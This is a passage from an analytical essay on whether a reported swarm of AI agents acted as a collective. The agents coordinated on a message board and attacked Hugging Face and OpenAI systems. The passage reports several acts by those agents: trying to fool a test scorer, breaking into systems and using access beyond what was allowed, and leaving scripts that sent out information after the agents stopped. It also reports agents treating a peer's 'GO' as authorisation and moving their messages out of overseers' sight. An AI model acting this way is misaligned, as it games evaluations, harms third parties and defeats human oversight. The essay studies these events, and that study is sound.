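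The investigators' statement that the board believed a scorer would read transcripts holds up fairly well, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the statement is read. Several agents wrote about such a scorer, and the agent that coordinated much of the work organised projects around it. On the summative reading, however, the statement is true only if most of the roughly 1,200 agents held the belief. The published counts make that plausible but don't establish it. Nearly all the agents sampled from the attack's busiest hour had expressed an interest in the scorer, but they could have wanted to know how it worked without believing that it read transcripts. The percentages for tampering don't measure this belief either. The evidence is stronger if the statement is read as being about the assumptions behind the agents' joint work.

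### Does a short account need a group that believes things?

The engineer might argue that summarizing makes collective description unavoidable. Nobody can read the whole log, so people need a short account. A short account can't cover every agent, so it must describe what the group did.

The last step doesn't follow. A summary can leave out the agents' names and still be about individuals, as in "Agents that read the proposal usually took on part of the work, even if they doubted that the test was rigged." The sentence would be just as short for 1,200 agents as for four. It describes a typical disposition and a relation between agents, which is the form of explanation that Watkins wanted, without attributing any belief or decision to the board. Because readers have limited time, a summarizer has to generalize about agents, but it doesn't have to attribute attitudes to the group.

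The two versions differ more when a manager asks whether the work will continue if she shuts down agent 7. "The board adopted the plan" suggests that it will, because a group's decision normally outlasts the member who proposed it. The sentence about typical agents doesn't indicate either way. The colleague can fix this by adding that the agents treated the plan as settled and would hold one another to it.

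If he keeps adding such details, his version may eventually imply everything the engineer's does. She can point out that he knew what to add only because he already understood what it is for a group to adopt a plan. He can answer, correctly, that where he got the idea doesn't affect what his sentence means. But he still relies on the concept of a group decision to write his explanation, even though the words don't appear in it. This is some evidence that the concept is hard to do without in practice, though it doesn't show that his version is missing any fact.

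He could also accept that people need sentences about the board but say that these only help the reader, as an index helps us find a passage without explaining what happens in it. If he is right, the investigators needed summaries because people read slowly, and that need is not evidence about what caused the attack.

The comparison doesn't quite fit what the investigators did, because they used collective categories before they had a result to present. They could report that the agents' effort had shifted from tricking the scorer to attacking Hugging Face only because a model had first sorted the messages into lines of work that many agents shared, which gave them something to count. Still, the colleague can define a line of work as a set of messages from agents with similar aims. The investigators also adapted the categories to their instruments, merging two that a model kept confusing.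 So their method required them to group what the agents did, but not to assume that the group had aims of its own.

The agents also summarized their work for one another. The agent that started the main board compiled its findings for a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer decided not to inspect some source code because its predecessor already had. The summary therefore changed what an agent did, as well as helping people who studied the incident later. Similarly, an agent read that "the collective" needed something and decided to help, so anyone explaining its decision has to mention the idea of a collective. But an agent can act on a belief about a collective even if there isn't one, just as chemists planned experiments around phlogiston.

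The reader's-aid reply is therefore right that needing a summary proves nothing about causes, but it does not follow that every statement about a group is only a reading aid. If "the board adopted the plan" correctly predicts that work will continue after any one agent stops, it describes something that holds across many different histories of individual agents. Testing this prediction requires rerunning the system, no matter how quickly someone can read the logs.

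### A model that could read everything

Between them, the models read the whole log in July, but no single model read all of it at once. Each read only part of a transcript at a time, and the models that wrote the reports worked mostly from what other models had selected.

The model would not need summaries to save time. If someone asked what agent 12 did at noon, it could look up the answer. It would need to generalize only when a question went beyond the log, such as whether another group of agents would also try to evade a test. That group would write different messages in a different order, so the model would have to work out which features of the first log matter. These might include whether a group has adopted a plan, shares of agents, as in the naming game, or something people have no word for.

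A little evidence suggests that broader categories help models as well as people. Yan and colleagues also studied their Diplomacy records using features from a language model's activations. When they described one feature at a time, 9 of 20 descriptions helped other models tell early play from late play. After a model grouped related features, 26 of 29 descriptions helped.

Those models were given only short excerpts, so they were far from unlimited readers. Yan and colleagues had also removed the less interesting features before grouping the rest, which may explain part of the improvement. The groups described one player's habits, such as dividing the map into spheres of influence, rather than anything several players believed or decided together.

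Researchers could test the question more directly by training a model to predict what each agent will do next from many logs of groups at work, with words such as "board" and "collective" removed. They could then search the model's activations for a pattern that tracks whether a group has adopted a plan, and alter that pattern as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced "spider" with "ant". If one change altered the predictions for every agent in the group, including doubters like agent 12, the model would probably be using a collective category that nobody had given it. If the researchers found no such pattern and had to change what the model represented about each agent separately, the colleague would have an example of a reader that predicts a group's behavior without using a collective category.

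## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: one collective or many separate agents

Three days after the two reports on the incident came out, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described it as the story of three "secret AI civilizations". The first consisted of the agents that had been leaving each other notes since May. The second attacked Hugging Face. The third found the second's message board and then broke into OpenAI's own systems. Patel compared the agent that started the main board to Philip of Macedon and the agent that took over its work to Alexander the Great.

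*How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that Anil Seth, a consciousness researcher at the University of Sussex, called the essay "dangerously misleading" for describing technical systems in human terms. Patel replied that if he came across an alien species behaving like this, he would call it a civilization without hesitation. He also thought nobody could make sense of the agents' actions without words such as "motivation" and "collaboration".

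In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport gives a much more mundane account. He calls an agent a prompt loop because it is an ordinary program that keeps prompting a language model. Models get confused by very long prompts, so the program often hands a single step to a new loop with a short prompt, and on his account a "swarm" is just a way of managing prompts.

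Readers objected that this was not what had happened in July, and on September 1 Newport added the correction that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops, each of which did little or no delegating. He had originally explained the agents' cooperation by saying that one program had divided up its task. In the corrected version, nobody had given them a joint task, so their cooperation needs another explanation. His description of the loop is still accurate, but it would be just as accurate for a thousand agents that never exchanged a message, so we can't use it to determine whether these agents acted together.

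One of Newport's readers defended the intentional stance, arguing that it gives testable predictions. For example, the agents would probably not have done much of what they did if they had not believed that the scorer would check how they got their answers. Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, similarly argues that we predict agents' behaviour much better by treating them as human-like. But both arguments work even if only single agents have beliefs, so someone can reject Newport's reluctance to talk about AI motives and still think that Patel's civilizations were many separate agents.

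### Three sentences about the board

The investigators made at least three kinds of statement about the agents as a group. They ascribed a belief to the board, credited the collective with results that single agents could not have achieved, and described rules that its members followed. The engineer's colleague could try to paraphrase each kind:

| About the group | About individual agents |
|---|---|
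| The board believed that the scorer would read transcripts. | Many agents on the board believed this, because they had read the paper about the test or heard it from another agent, and they planned their joint work accordingly. |
| The collective achieved things that no single agent could have. | Some agents left scripts that sent out information after the agents themselves had stopped, and other agents used it. |
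| Agents on the board kept to HOLD and VETO rules. | An agent that read HOLD or VETO often stopped what it was planning, expected others to do the same, and complained if they didn't. |

This paraphrase of the belief loses very little, and it adds where the belief came from. Many agents had read the same paper, so they could have reached the same wrong conclusion separately, like the people in the park who all ran from the rain. Other agents heard it from their peers. For instance, the agent that started the board warned its successor that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning it would check how an agent had obtained the secret string.

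The sentence about the board might also imply that the agents would have kept trying to fool the scorer even if most of them had privately stopped believing that it read transcripts. But nobody has tested this, and the investigators probably didn't mean to imply it.

An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees what the scorer does next. To get around this, agent 49903 suggested leaving behind a script that would detect when another program read the secret string and then send a message to the board. Several agents that were running out of budget tried it. Later, the successor to the board's founder assigned other agents to recruit more volunteers. One volunteer, URI23816B, received suggestions and code from about a dozen agents. After it submitted its answer, its script posted the beginning of the command that had started the scorer.

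No agent could have learned this alone, yet the explanation refers only to agents, scripts and messages. Similarly, four relay runners can carry a baton 400 metres faster than any of them alone, and nobody concludes that the team has a mind. So the paraphrase loses nothing, and the agents' achievement is evidence that they were organised, not that the group had beliefs.

The claim is also less certain for other results, such as building easier versions of the programs that agents were supposed to attack. Greenblatt and his colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent would probably have failed to match several of these results. But they admit this is hard to know without more experiments, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

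The agents' conventions are harder to paraphrase. In one team, agent B was responsible for a file in a shared cache. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy, but only B was supposed to write to the cache. D asked itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It looked at how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when no agent vetoed the plan. B later thanked D for taking over.

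In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis analysed a convention as, roughly, a regularity that people keep to because they expect others to keep to it too. His analysis explains much of what D did in terms of individuals. D waited because it expected B to reply or others to object. But D also reasoned about ownership, precedent and breaking a rule. The colleague has to include these ideas to give D's reasons, and he is then describing an agent that thinks about its team's rules.

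A rule of this kind exists if enough agents treat it as one, so he can't dismiss it as something D merely believed in, as chemists once believed in phlogiston. Two mailboxes on the same board show how much depends on the other agents. On July 9, one agent created a mailbox for itself and announced it, but nobody ever posted there. About five hours later, another agent did much the same thing, apparently independently. This time other agents left messages, and the practice spread and became a convention.

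The colleague can include other agents' responses among the relations between individuals, so he still has all the facts. But his paraphrase leaves out that the convention could continue with different agents, which is part of the reason for mentioning the convention.

The evidence on whether agents followed these rules is mixed. One agent proposed a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that somebody had changed shared files despite its HOLD. A third noted that many agents were ignoring a hold but decided to respect it anyway. Greenblatt and his colleagues give examples of agents following the rules and breaking them, but don't report how often agents complied.

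### Why this agent joined, and why there was an attack

*In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit, 1992) defends using both kinds of explanation. Suppose a sealed flask of boiling water cracks. We could explain this by citing the molecule that struck the glass and broke a particular bond, or by citing the boiling, which made it almost certain that some molecule would strike hard enough to break one.

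The story about the molecule describes how this crack came about. Explaining the crack by the boiling water adds that the flask would have cracked even if that molecule had been somewhere else. For Jackson and Pettit, the two explanations give different information about the same event, so having the first is no reason to give up the second.

Alan Garfinkel made the related point in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) that a question about why something happened usually contains a hidden contrast. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton is supposed to have answered, "That's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of robbing something else.

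Garfinkel also considered a fox eating a rabbit. This fox ate the rabbit at that moment because the rabbit came too close. But the large number of foxes may better explain why the rabbit was eaten at all, since another fox would probably have caught it if this one hadn't.

We can ask two similar questions about July:

- **Why did this agent join the attack instead of doing something else?** JAN183411, the first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, hoped to find records of earlier attempts at its task. It also noted that it had a large budget and could help others. Its transcript is the right place to look for this answer.
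- **Why was there an attack, whichever agents were present?** A possible answer is that OpenAI had given thousands of very persistent agents impossible tasks and a place where they could exchange messages. If one agent had not found a way into Hugging Face, another might well have done so.

The second answer doesn't depend on any particular agent, but it also doesn't attribute a belief or goal to the group. Unemployment can explain crime without being an agent, and conditions shared by thousands of agents can likewise explain an attack. So the engineer could be right that the incident needs a collective-level explanation even if Patel is wrong about civilizations.

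The security engineer Heidy Khlaaf offers an answer of this kind, stressing, according to Rao, that OpenAI ran persistent agents with reduced safeguards in a poorly isolated environment. Rao agrees that this explains how the agents got out, but he doesn't think it explains why they organised themselves. The difference matters because if the conditions would have led almost any set of agents to attack, removing the ringleaders would not have helped much. Bariach (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, likewise argues that making each model well behaved is not enough, because safety will also depend on the world that agents share.

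### A board that came back

The return of the agents' message board looks like strong evidence for a collective. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a new copy of the software service that agents had been using to leave messages, which erased everything they had written. But agents were leaving messages again within a day of the next round's start.

None of the old messages had survived, so the new agents could not have learned the practice by reading them. But OpenAI reports that it had trained the main model "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration", and that part of this training took place while the earlier board existed. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious kinds, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The agents of July 8 probably shared a habit their model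 had acquired in training. That explains the board's return by a disposition of each agent, as Watkins would have wanted, without requiring a group that lasted from June to July.

The third civilization, as Patel calls it, is a better case of continuity. After July 13, later agents rediscovered the July board and adopted its method of signing messages, which earlier agents had introduced to prevent impersonation. On July 19, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. An explanation based only on the agents' training would leave out this transmission through records, but one that also covered what the agents read would include it.

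### Nearly everyone joined

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. This could be the response of a group that had changed its plan, but we would also expect it from separate agents with nearly the same weights. If each agent had a 90% chance of joining once it read that there was a way into Hugging Face, regardless of what the others did, about 480 of the 533 would join.

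Participation rose quickly from about 20% after an agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. That news gave every agent a better reason to join, but the agents already involved could also use it to recruit others. The timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the rise. To find out, we would need to know whether agents that had seen the same technical news were more likely to join if they had also seen more of their peers join. Some of the 533 agents may also have taken part only briefly.

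The way agents handed over their work is better evidence of organisation. An agent with much more budget left received the notes of the board's founder and took over as a coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that could be traced back to it. The projects therefore had a structure that outlasted the founder's leadership.

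Even so, useful notes would have helped any agent with the same task, whether or not it thought of itself as part of a group. The fall in activity on July 12 doesn't favor either view, because the main coordinators and many other agents stopped at the same time.

### What the agents wanted

The AI system's analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour seems to support the individual reading, although the investigators could not check it closely. It found that 97 agents were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in credentials or infrastructure that agents could share. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 of the 100 agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30.

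Most of the agents wrote about what they hoped to find, and few wrote about the group. But agents can have their own motives and still act together. Every household in a village may want a well for its own use. If the households divide up the digging and hold each other to their shares, they are digging the well together. Likewise, each of the 97 agents could have wanted the same information for itself, and they could have pursued it jointly.

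When agents did help one another, they might have been trading favours or acting out of loyalty to the group. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, suggests that agents like these may be forming tribes rather than swarms, which would fit the loyalty explanation.

Trading favours explains very little of what the investigators saw. In one case, an agent asked another to run a process that would help replace its target program, and offered to do the same in return. Such deals were rare, and agents usually shared what they had found without asking for anything. They also don't seem to have left the common work to others to concentrate on their own tasks. An agent that sets up a script to report on the scorer after the agent itself has stopped running can't expect a favour in return. One agent that did this described it as altruistic.

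Loyalty explains these cases better, but the agents' reasons were often mixed. KAM1196A had promised to try to bring down its own target program, which would almost certainly have made it fail its task. It wrote, "We should obey collective," and then tried to put off the experiment for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise. KAM1196A eventually reasoned that fairness was a reason to go ahead, that many others would benefit, and that it had little chance of passing anyway because it had already seen the secret string. Patel reasonably uses this as an example of an agent that knew it was making a sacrifice, but the agent also thought the sacrifice was small.

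Agents that learned to collaborate in training could behave the same way without either trade or loyalty. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work through an official tool, and agents on the board may have treated messages from their peers as instructions. Rao describes an agent that had recognised that attacking Hugging Face would cause unauthorised harm. When another agent posted GO, the first agent concluded that "authorization" had arrived and went ahead. The group did affect this agent, because it treated a peer's message as authoritative, but it may have learned to do so in training that had nothing to do with this board.

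OpenAI calls the agents a "collective". That seems justified for the organised work on the board, where agents assigned tasks, passed on results, invented rules and objected when others broke them. The evidence that the collective had beliefs or goals of its own is much weaker, because the individual agents' motives and shared training explain most of it.

### An experiment that could decide

Rao proposes an experiment that would give many agents difficult separate tasks and a safe place to store messages, with all of OpenAI's security mistakes corrected. If the agents organised themselves again, bad security would explain how the agents in the incident escaped but not why they cooperated. The experiment would be a valuable test of Khlaaf's explanation, but it would not show whether the agents were a collective or many similar agents, because both readings predict that agents with the same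 training would organise themselves again.

To do that, researchers would need to run many groups in a simulated world and change one thing at a time:

- **What agents can tell each other.** Some groups exchange no messages, some receive only factual findings, and some can write whatever they like. If the groups with factual findings attack as often as those that can write freely, then requests, assignments and talk of a collective did not make an attack more likely.
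- **Which agents are present.** In some groups, researchers replace every agent halfway through but keep the messages. In others, they keep the agents and erase the messages, both from the board and from the agents' memories. If a plan survives only where the messages do, its continuity depends on the board and not just on what the agents are disposed to do.
- **How the model was trained.** Researchers repeat the experiment with a version of the model that has had no training in collaboration. If its agents still work on difficult tasks but no longer form a group, the training explains the cooperation.
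- **What agents believe.** Researchers privately prove to most of the agents that the scorer doesn't read transcripts, and hold back any message that would spread the news.

The last change would test the claim that "the board believed" something about the scorer. If the agents that know the truth stop trying to fool the scorer and only the others continue, the colleague's paraphrase passes the test, because counting the agents that hold the belief is enough to predict what the group will do.

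But suppose that most agents know the truth and carry on anyway, because the plan is still on the board and they expect the others to rely on them. The group would then act on an assumption that most of its members reject, much like the court whose verdict most of its judges would not have reached alone. Some philosophers would say that the group accepted the assumption without believing it. Either way, the colleague could no longer predict the group's behaviour just by counting what its members believed about the scorer. He would also have to consider the plan and what the agents expected of one another.
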